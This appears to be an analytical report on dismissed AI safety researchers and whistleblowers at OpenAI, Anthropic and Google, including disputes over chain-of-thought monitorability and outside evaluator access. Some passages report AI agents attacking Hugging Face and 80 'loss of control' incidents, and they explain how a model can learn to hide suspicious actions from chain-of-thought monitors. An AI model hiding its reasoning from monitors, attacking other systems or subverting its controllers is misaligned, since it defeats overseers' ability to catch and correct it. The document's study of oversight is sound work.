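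OpenAI did not immediately respond to the podcast interview. In July 2024 a spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, told The New York Times that the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns, but that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with "many of the claims he has since made about our work". The disagreement covered both his description of OpenAI's security and the circumstances of his departure, according to Goldman's *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (2025).

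Bourgeois did not explain which claims were wrong. OpenAI does not seem to have published the leaked document or described it publicly, so outsiders know its contents only from Aschenbrenner, whom the company accused of leaking it. A company may have good reasons to say little about a former employee, including privacy and the risk of a lawsuit.

### The document he shared

Aschenbrenner says the leak was a "brainstorming document on preparedness, safety, and security measures" that OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He spent a day writing it in 2023 and sent it to three outside researchers for feedback. He says he first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. The document still linked to some internal slides, but outsiders could not open the slides. He shared it as a Google Doc from his OpenAI account, so he was probably not trying to hide anything.

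When Aschenbrenner asked what had been confidential, OpenAI reportedly cited a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He replies that OpenAI had already announced a four-year plan for Superalignment, which would have run until 2027. This is only a partial answer, because a public deadline for a research project is different from the date by which a company privately expects AGI. If the part about preparedness described OpenAI's own plans, the three researchers may also have learned something new from it. Still, it is hard to see how a competitor could have used the information.

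Both sides could be right, because a harmless document can still be confidential. Settling the question would require the version he sent, the terms he had agreed to, and OpenAI's public statements up to that date.

Aschenbrenner also says that OpenAI's researchers shared safety ideas with outsiders "all the time". He says the few dozen former colleagues with whom he has discussed his dismissal all thought it was insane. He does not name them, and people may be reluctant to tell a former colleague that he deserved to lose his job. Joshua Achiam, objecting to the Right to Warn letter, wrote that staff could freely discuss the risks of AGI in public as long as they didn't disclose confidential information. His statement is consistent with either account, since it doesn't establish whether a draft like Aschenbrenner's counted as confidential.

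OpenAI's records could show how often other employees shared similar drafts and whether it punished them. If they did so regularly without being punished, the leak was probably a pretext for firing Aschenbrenner. If OpenAI had warned staff to stop, or had disciplined others for the same thing, its explanation would be much stronger. Izmailov's case might be a useful comparison, but outsiders do not know what he allegedly leaked.

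Some colleagues considered Aschenbrenner careless with secrets. Several researchers told Goldman that at a holiday party, Aschenbrenner had told Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, how many GPUs OpenAI had. GPUs are the chips used to train AI models, and a company's total gives rivals an idea of what it can build. Two people said they had overheard the remark, but Aschenbrenner and Wang both deny the exchange. Goldman reports that the alleged remark had nothing to do with the dismissal.

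### Whether the memo cost him his job

The two accounts of the memo may be compatible. When Patel asked for clarification, Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI had fired him instead of warning him because he already had a warning for the memo. Employers often punish a second offence more severely than a first. OpenAI may therefore have believed it was firing him for a leak, and he may also be right that he would have kept his job if he had not written to the board.

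In that case, Bourgeois's denial would be misleading. OpenAI could reply that it had warned Aschenbrenner for bypassing his managers, not for worrying about security, and Patel suggested a similar defence in the interview. But a board cannot oversee executives if it hears only what they choose to tell it. OpenAI's directors were also responsible for its nonprofit mission, so a serious security weakness was clearly their concern.

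Office politics may have mattered too. Aschenbrenner told The New York Times that his dismissal was politically motivated, and The Information described him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman. If the lawyer did ask about loyalty and the events of November, the investigation was about more than a document. thezvi also finds it suspicious that many who refused to sign the staff letter left within six months. This is weaker evidence, because few people refused and those who already disagreed with the leadership were more likely to resign anyway, as Jan Leike did.

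Aschenbrenner had also pressed executives to keep their public commitments. He told Patel that OpenAI had decided not to keep its 20 percent promise on computing power. He is a named source for this claim from inside the Superalignment team, but he left before the team dissolved and was partly referring to press reports.

Aschenbrenner may have been fired simply because he annoyed too many people. He admits he was not always diplomatic about security. A current OpenAI researcher told Goldman that Aschenbrenner was willing to "piss off the higher-ups, to a degree I found alarming". Others valued his persistence. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years at OpenAI, recalled that his own proposal for marking ChatGPT's output as machine-written had stalled until Aschenbrenner took responsibility for pushing it.

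According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI promoted him a few months before it fired him, and Sutskever supported the promotion and called him "amazing". The promotion probably came after the warning, which makes it less likely that OpenAI fired him in revenge for the memo. However, the decision to dismiss him may have been made by different people.

The written warning and any notes from the dismissal meeting would show how much weight OpenAI gave to the memo. Messages about the start of the investigation would be even more useful, because they could show what prompted it. OpenAI's explanation would be stronger if it found the shared document before questioning Aschenbrenner. By his account, the questioning came first, and the search then turned up a document that was more than six months old. That order would suggest that OpenAI was looking for a reason to fire him, unless it had started by investigating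 some other leak.

The memo probably played some part in Aschenbrenner's dismissal. His account is detailed and includes facts that don't help him, and OpenAI has rejected his conclusion without publicly correcting the details. But he gave it to a friend, not under oath, in an interview that also promoted his new essay and investment firm. Outsiders can't tell whether the memo was the main reason or only made the penalty for another offence harsher.

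### "Situational Awareness" and the investment firm

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, at the same time as the interview. He argued that steady growth in computing power and better training methods could lead to AGI within a few years and then to superintelligence. In the interview he compared GPT-4 to a smart high-school student and expected models to match the smartest experts by 2027 or 2028. He wanted governments to treat this as a matter of national security, particularly because of competition with China.

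The essay reached many more people than his memo, including national security officials. Aaronson called it "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read". Others told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had mostly written up what people at the leading AI companies already believed. Some safety researchers thought he had sold out by turning their warnings into a pitch to investors.

His investment firm, also called Situational Awareness, started with money from Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. It mainly bought shares in companies that would benefit as AI infrastructure was built, such as chip makers and electricity suppliers. The speed of the launch made some former colleagues suspect that he had prepared it while still at OpenAI, but Goldman cites no proof.

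By October 2025 Aschenbrenner's firm managed more than $1.5 billion. It gained 439 percent in the first half of 2026, partly by investing borrowed money. Then AI shares fell, banks demanded more collateral, and the firm had to sell almost all its publicly traded shares to the investment firm Citadel, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. It lost 65 percent in the third quarter but was still up 88.5 percent for the year at the end of September, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter and Still Finished September up 88.5%*.

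The latest reliable estimate of the firm's size is a little over $10 billion, mostly in private investments, from a Financial Times report that Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* summarised on 19 November 2026. The Financial Times put its size before the crisis at more than $20 billion and CNBC put the peak at $45 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks*. The two outlets may have counted borrowed money differently or referred to different dates.

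Aschenbrenner has earned far more since his dismissal than the equity he turned down, but he couldn't have counted on that in April 2024. His firm holds an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic, so he now has a financial interest in OpenAI's main rival, though he gave his account of the dismissal when he was just launching the firm.

### OpenAI's later security changes

By July 2024 OpenAI had appointed Paul Nakasone to its board and to the new Safety and Security Committee. Nakasone, a retired general, had led the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic spying for the US government and protects its secrets. In September, OpenAI promised tighter controls on internal access and more security staff.

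These steps fit Aschenbrenner's complaint, especially the appointment of Nakasone, who knew how foreign governments steal secrets. But OpenAI had other reasons to take them, since it had to respond to the 2023 hack and protect increasingly valuable models. Matt Knight, its head of security, told The New York Times that the company had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT. There is no public evidence that the memo led to any of the changes. If Aschenbrenner sent it before November 2023, most of the directors who could have received it had left the board by the time Nakasone joined. OpenAI's treatment of internal critics came under scrutiny again in October 2026, when it dismissed three safety researchers.

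## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang at the same time, and the news came out on 1 October 2026. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The three deny it and believe they were dismissed for continuing to press OpenAI on safety. As in Leopold Aschenbrenner's case, the dispute is over whether the stated reason was a pretext. Outsiders know more about what led up to these dismissals than about his, because three people have described it and OpenAI has answered some of their points.

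### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Balesni, Korbak and Wang wanted AI companies to preserve the monitorability of their models, which is how far people can tell what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought. The chain of thought is the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI introduced reasoning models in late 2024, and companies adopted the technique because it improved answers in mathematics and programming. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, called the readability of the reasoning a "happy coincidence" in *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

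A standard language model can do only a limited amount of computing for each word it produces. To solve a long problem, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, and a person or a second AI model can read them too. If an agent writes that it should delete a log before anybody looks, a monitor may stop it in time. OpenAI used its agents' chains of thought to work out how they had attacked Hugging Face in July.

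Engineers could instead build models that carry long lists of numbers from one step to the next without turning them into words. Researchers call this "neuralese". Such a model might reason for longer and lose less information, but nobody could simply read its reasoning.

A readable chain of thought isn't always truthful, because a model can leave out whatever decided its answer. If its developers penalise it for writing about suspicious actions, it may learn to stop mentioning them but still take them. Even so, an incomplete account is more useful to a monitor than none.

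In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper that called the chain of thought a "rare glimpse into how AI agents make decisions" and argued for preserving it. Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors. A company that gives up a more powerful design may fall behind one that doesn't, so Balesni wanted the companies to agree to give it up together. In a post quoted by thezvi, he put the chance that AI will kill all humans above 10 percent, and thought avoiding neuralese was among the best things the industry could do to lower it, though not enough.

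Such an agreement would be hard to enforce because companies keep their model designs secret. An outsider would need to see much of how a model worked to confirm that its developer was complying.

### Access for outside evaluators

Third-party evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, said in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It added that many risks depend on a company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs. Apollo wanted evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Sam Altman had promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to allow this.

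Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact when METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to prevent outsiders from viewing the company's intellectual property, and OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry.

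Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators at first had two days on site, and that later visits brought the total to six. That was a short time for such an inquiry, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Their report still gave the public far more information about the attack than it had before.

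Wang's main worry was speed. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, the researchers say that she coined the term "pacing" and that the July letter from AI company employees adopted it. The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* reports their claim that nearly 400 people at OpenAI signed the letter.

### From a proposal to a leak inquiry

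In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing designs that would reason for longer but write down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. After OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about the proposal, he also gave Greenblatt a copy, which he says contained no company secrets. Whether he broke a rule could depend on the terms of that permission, which might have covered discussing the proposal but not sharing the text. He and the company might also disagree about which details were secret.

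Meanwhile, METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. He was campaigning against a kind of model design while helping to investigate a company that might be using it. Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted app that can automatically delete messages after a set time.

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused" on X, though he too worried about setting off a race towards models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI told its staff that it was investigating a leak. The inquiry suggests that the company believed real information had leaked, though it doesn't prove that the article was accurate.

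OpenAI's security investigators called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of those chats had disappearing messages turned on. A week later, OpenAI fired the three in separate meetings, all at 2 p.m. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out, and that he then learned the other two had also been fired.

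Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential, and METR has since hired him. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. In its public statements, OpenAI accuses them of mishandling information but does not blame them for the article.

### What OpenAI told each of them

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for "the way I communicated with METR" and put nothing in writing. He objected that talking to METR was his job, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He wrote in his post on 8 October that he had received no details of what he had said or done. He later told the Wall Street Journal that the company had complained of "unsanctioned channels". He and Balesni both said OpenAI's leaders had cited the disappearing messages. Korbak evidently knew somewhat more about the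 complaint than his first post suggested.

OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak considers disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. They protect secrets if someone steals a phone, but they also prevent an employer from checking later what an employee sent.

Balesni says that OpenAI accused him in his exit call of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. The three wrote in their letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also wrote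 that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. OpenAI does not seem to have said publicly whether anyone authorised those contacts.

Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting work, and she asked IT to remove it nearly a year before her dismissal, but it never did. In September she accidentally opened a sensitive message in a phone app, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, which relays a TechCrunch story. She says she told the executive soon afterwards and did not share the contents.

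OpenAI's spokeswoman responded that the company did not object to the access itself, which makes the accusation harder to understand. If Wang was allowed into the inbox, OpenAI must have objected to which messages she opened or what she did with them. The word "repeatedly" suggests more than the single accident she describes. The company's email logs should show how often she opened the executive's messages, and its IT records should show whether she had asked to lose the access.

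OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company did not answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies they had broken.

### The letter of 8 October and OpenAI's reply

The three published a letter on 8 October addressed to members of OpenAI's board and to its Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that they had "acted in line with OpenAI's mission and within the working norms of the time". The wording is careful, because an employee can follow working norms and still break a written policy that nobody has enforced.

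They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to preserve monitorability, and to let its safety researchers keep talking openly with others in the field. They also wanted it to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They feared that the way OpenAI had handled and announced the dismissals had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak".

Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which of their own conversations might get them fired. Korbak later said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in making the dismissals look harmful, and people who are afraid to speak are unlikely to confirm his account publicly.

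OpenAI evidently had the letter before it was published. On 7 October one of its research leaders told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. Two days later OpenAI posted a note in which its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". They added that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith.

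OpenAI gave up little by agreeing with the recommendations. As thezvi points out, it would have expressed support for them whatever it thought. The research leaders accepted that monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", but they did not promise to avoid unreadable designs while competitors could still use them.

### A real breach or a pretext

OpenAI could make a better case than it has made in public. The designs of its models are among its most valuable secrets, and a news story about one of them had just appeared. Its investigators then found that employees who opposed such designs had been writing to an outside campaigner on an unapproved app set to erase messages. An employer in that position can't find out what its staff have disclosed, and might reasonably stop trusting them with secrets even without proof of a leak. Anthropic guards the same kind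 of information. In October it agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", but told its employees not to share model architectures with them.

Some of the evidence also counts against the idea that OpenAI simply wanted to silence critics. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. If nearly 400 employees signed the July letter, signing it can't by itself explain why three of them lost their jobs. OpenAI must also have known that firing three prominent safety researchers so soon after its agents had attacked another company would look bad, so it had good reason not to fire them unless it thought the misconduct was serious.

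The first reason to suspect that OpenAI's stated grounds were a pretext is whom it dismissed. Between them, the three had leading roles in the METR inquiry, the call for slower development and the campaign for a shared standard on monitorability. Wang's alleged offence had no obvious connection with METR, Signal or the article in The Information, yet OpenAI dismissed her at the same time as the others. A single investigation may have found several kinds of misconduct, or OpenAI may have wanted to get rid of three critics and needed a reason for each.

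Korbak's and Balesni's alleged offences were close to their assigned work. OpenAI had named Korbak to the team that dealt with METR, and Greenblatt was working for METR on the inquiry. The investigators also questioned other employees. If some of them had talked to outsiders on Signal and kept their jobs, the ban on unapproved apps can't fully explain the dismissals.

OpenAI's refusal to explain itself is harder to interpret. The company says it keeps employment matters private, but that wouldn't prevent it from giving the three researchers a written explanation, which they say they never received. It may have feared a lawsuit, as it may have in Aschenbrenner's case. OpenAI told Aschenbrenner specifically why it had fired him, thezvi notes, and looked worse as a result.

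Korbak and Balesni used disappearing messages on an app that OpenAI had not approved, and neither denies it. Nobody has published evidence that they gave away a secret, or that Wang misused what she read. Dismissal seems a harsh penalty for using an unapproved app, unless OpenAI had clearly warned them or had found something worse. Managers may also have grown tired of the three and judged a real violation more severely than they would have in anyone else.

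OpenAI has not published the policies, its investigators' findings or a description of the sensitive information. It has not said whether it found The Information's source. The three researchers do not seem to have published the proposal that Balesni shared, the permission he relied on, or Wang's requests to the IT department. They may no longer have copies, and publishing internal documents could breach their confidentiality agreements. The deleted Signal messages are probably lost to both sides, so even if they were harmless, Korbak and Balesni can no longer use them to prove it.

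### The House letter and two earlier warnings

Congressman Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who had already questioned OpenAI about its hacking incidents, said on the day the news broke that it "looks like they're firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. At the start of September, his office had published letters to OpenAI and Anthropic in which he called their unwillingness to give Congress information "deeply concerning".

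On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November, according to Constantin's *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (2026). They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They urged Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

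Full answers would settle much of the dispute, but the signatories belonged to the House minority party and could not compel OpenAI to provide those answers. OpenAI is not known to have replied publicly, although it may have done so privately.

The lawmakers also wrote that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers' letter cites The New York Times for this account and does not independently confirm it. They complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in its 31 August reply to Casar.

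If the account is accurate, these two employees gave one of the most useful warnings of any AI company insider, because before the attack they identified a specific weakness and told the people who could fix it. The reported answer resembles William Saunders's testimony that OpenAI fitted its safety work around launch dates.

Around the time of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI said that when it tested its new monitors on a replay of the attack, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. Catching a known attack in a replay is easier than catching a new one as it happens, but the result suggests that better monitoring could have given the company time to act. The executives might reply that these monitors did not exist when the two employees spoke up, and that other warnings they received at the time did not come true. Only OpenAI's internal messages could show how specific the warnings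 were and whether anyone looked into them.

### California's lawsuit

In mid-November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its hacking incidents. According to his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He also accused OpenAI of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

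Bonta's summary of the suit does not mention the three dismissals, and it is unclear whether the full complaint does. The two employees' warnings could matter more to his case than the dismissals, because if executives were told that their monitoring was inadequate and went ahead anyway, that would help him show that OpenAI acted knowingly. The three researchers might also be useful witnesses, particularly Korbak, who worked on the inquiry into the attack.

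### The evaluator agreements of November

Balesni and Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but on 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models. The agreements offered much less access than Altman had promised in September. OpenAI offered the assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and conversations with staff.

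Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether models try to subvert the people who control them, whether training encourages this, and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the last question.

METR's assessment covers one training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader scope. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on the two organizations agreeing on its scope.

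Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour. According to thezvi, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but also publish some findings.

The tightest limits are on conversations with staff. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack.

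These limits protect trade secrets, but they would seriously hinder an employee with a concern. The two people who reportedly warned executives about monitoring could not have told Apollo confidentially unless OpenAI had already approved them. The three researchers had asked for clear rules on dealing with outside organisations. A list of approved names is clear, but it also lets the company decide which employees the assessors hear from.

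OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it confirms the information independently or OpenAI attests to it, but it may tell readers if OpenAI refuses to attest. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Readers should therefore be able to tell when something important is missing.

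Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that an investigation is not independent if the company controls so much of it. thezvi thought the projects worthwhile, but noted that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and agreed with the three researchers that the terms did not meet Altman's promise. Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he had seen outside evaluators haggling over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already made a public commitment, and says nobody had a good answer.

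It is unclear whether Balesni, Korbak or Wang has taken legal action against OpenAI or found a new job.

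## Public criticism by people who were still employed

Employees who criticise AI companies in public do not always lose their jobs. Shane Jones kept his at Microsoft after his letters, and in July 2026 more than 800 employees of AI companies signed a public warning without any known penalty for signing. Others, at Google and Microsoft, lost their jobs after protesting against their employers' work for Israel. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers has probably strengthened the common belief that criticising an AI company in public ends a career there.

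### Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research into making AI systems do what people intend), agreed with Jacob Coxon that AI could kill everyone. He also wrote that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was "not clearly on track" to find one, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

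Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, posted his own thread and stressed that he was speaking only for himself. He wrote that employees worried more the more senior they were. Nolan reports that Marks also said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or a calculated attempt to market the company through fear. If Anthropic had wanted the publicity, the fact that he kept his job would not show that it tolerates criticism, but there is no evidence that it asked him to post.

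Hubinger is not known to have been penalized for his criticism. Three weeks later, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) still described him as an Anthropic researcher. As with Jones, outsiders would not have seen a penalty milder than dismissal.

Anthropic would have found it hard to justify punishing him. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the year before that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that, after the posts, the company pointed to its policy on when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. On 28 September Anthropic filed a prospectus, which describes a company's business and risks to investors. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reported that the prospectus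 listed "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people "within our organization" had raised such concerns.

Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so the filing doesn't prove that Anthropic's managers share Hubinger's estimate. But the company could hardly fire a researcher for voicing a fear it was describing to investors. His case shows that an employee can say bluntly what the chief executive says more carefully, though it is weaker evidence about what happens to someone who contradicts the chief executive.

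### "Pacing the Frontier"

Hubinger, like Coxon, had signed "Pacing the Frontier", which came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face attack. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported the initiative, according to Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. to Back Global Effort* (2026).

The signatories warned that AI companies might soon automate their own research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wanted to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace the most advanced AI development.

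The workers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The Straits Times later described the statement as a call for an industry-wide slowdown, which goes further than the text does.

A launch-day copy of the list, saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total reached 1,224 the next day and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) wrote about it. Jasmine Wang, a signatory whom OpenAI later dismissed, eventually put the total at 1,386, including herself.

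On the evening of the launch, Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's employees had signed by dividing the number of names on the website by the number of employees shown on LinkedIn. His figures, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, were 3.3 percent for OpenAI (350 of 10,473 employees), 9.8 percent for Anthropic and 1.9 percent for Google DeepMind. If nearly 400 people at OpenAI eventually signed, as the three dismissed researchers say, its share rose to just under 4 percent.

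Wang's guess, quoted by thezvi, was 8 to 10 percent of all employees at the leading AI companies, much higher than Trask's total of about 4 percent for the three companies. LinkedIn's figures include salespeople and administrators, so the share among researchers was probably well above 4 percent, but nobody has published the numbers needed to calculate it.

### A letter the employer likes

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement within a day. Anthropic pointed out that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed. OpenAI agreed that the world might one day need to pace AI development and said it hoped to help the US government prepare for that. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed.

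The statement is a weak test of whether employees can speak freely, because a company's tolerance for criticism only shows when it hears something it would rather not. The signatories accused no company of misconduct, revealed no secrets, and addressed their request to the government. OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, so managers there could not have punished a junior researcher for signing without explaining why the chief scientist was allowed to.

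The statement's wording also made it easier to sign. thezvi, who supported the statement, thought it was deliberately ambiguous so that people with different views of the danger could agree on it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, complained that it was "softpedaling". Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had objected to the Right to Warn letter, signed this statement.

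Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have feared their managers, particularly if they signed before they knew the company would approve. Others may have worried about future employers or abuse from strangers. Employees at OpenAI, at least, were more willing to be named than they had been for the Right to Warn letter.

Some signatories took a larger risk by adding comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that people might soon want an international slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Such a ban would end OpenAI's main business. No penalty against either is publicly known. Meta's signatories also had less reason to feel safe, because their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a slowdown that September, although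 Meta's chief scientist had signed too.

An earlier letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", would be a better test because its signers asked their own employers to turn down an important customer. In early 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing the Pentagon's demands over surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Google did not turn the Pentagon down. Nobody seems to have published a follow-up on what happened to the signers.

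### Google's dismissals over Project Nimbus

Two years earlier, Google had reacted harshly to a protest over another government contract, Project Nimbus. Under the $1.2 billion contract, Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. On 16 April 2024, employees protested at Google offices in New York, Seattle and Sunnyvale, California. Sit-ins in New York and California lasted nearly ten hours, according to Alba and Love (2024). Police arrested nine people who refused to leave.

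Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 20 more the following week. National Review reports that No Tech for Apartheid, which organized the protests, put the total at about 50, a figure Google would not confirm. The protesters believed that the Israeli military was using the technology in Gaza, but Google denied this.

According to The Washington Times (2024), the company's stated reason was that the protesters had illegally disrupted its business. The workers disputed this and complained on 29 April to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces employees' right to act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. In the complaint, quoted by Claims Journal (2024), they described "a peaceful, non-disruptive protest" connected to their terms of employment. They also accused Google of punishing people for "perceived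 participation", which suggests that some denied taking part.

Both sides can't be entirely right about the disruption. A sit-in that lasts until the police arrive disrupts work in the room. But if Google dismissed people who had only watched or brought food, disruption would be a poor explanation for their dismissals. Security footage and Google's staff interviews could show what each person did.

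The NLRB is not known to have ruled on the complaint. An earlier case against Google over protests at work also ended without a ruling. Six current and former employees had accused the company of stifling their organising against possible cloud sales to US immigration authorities. The hearings stopped during a dispute over whether the NLRB could make Google's legal chief, Kent Walker, testify, and Google then settled, according to Reuters' *Google settles over firing of workers protesting immigration cloud deal* (2022).

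### Microsoft and the Israeli military

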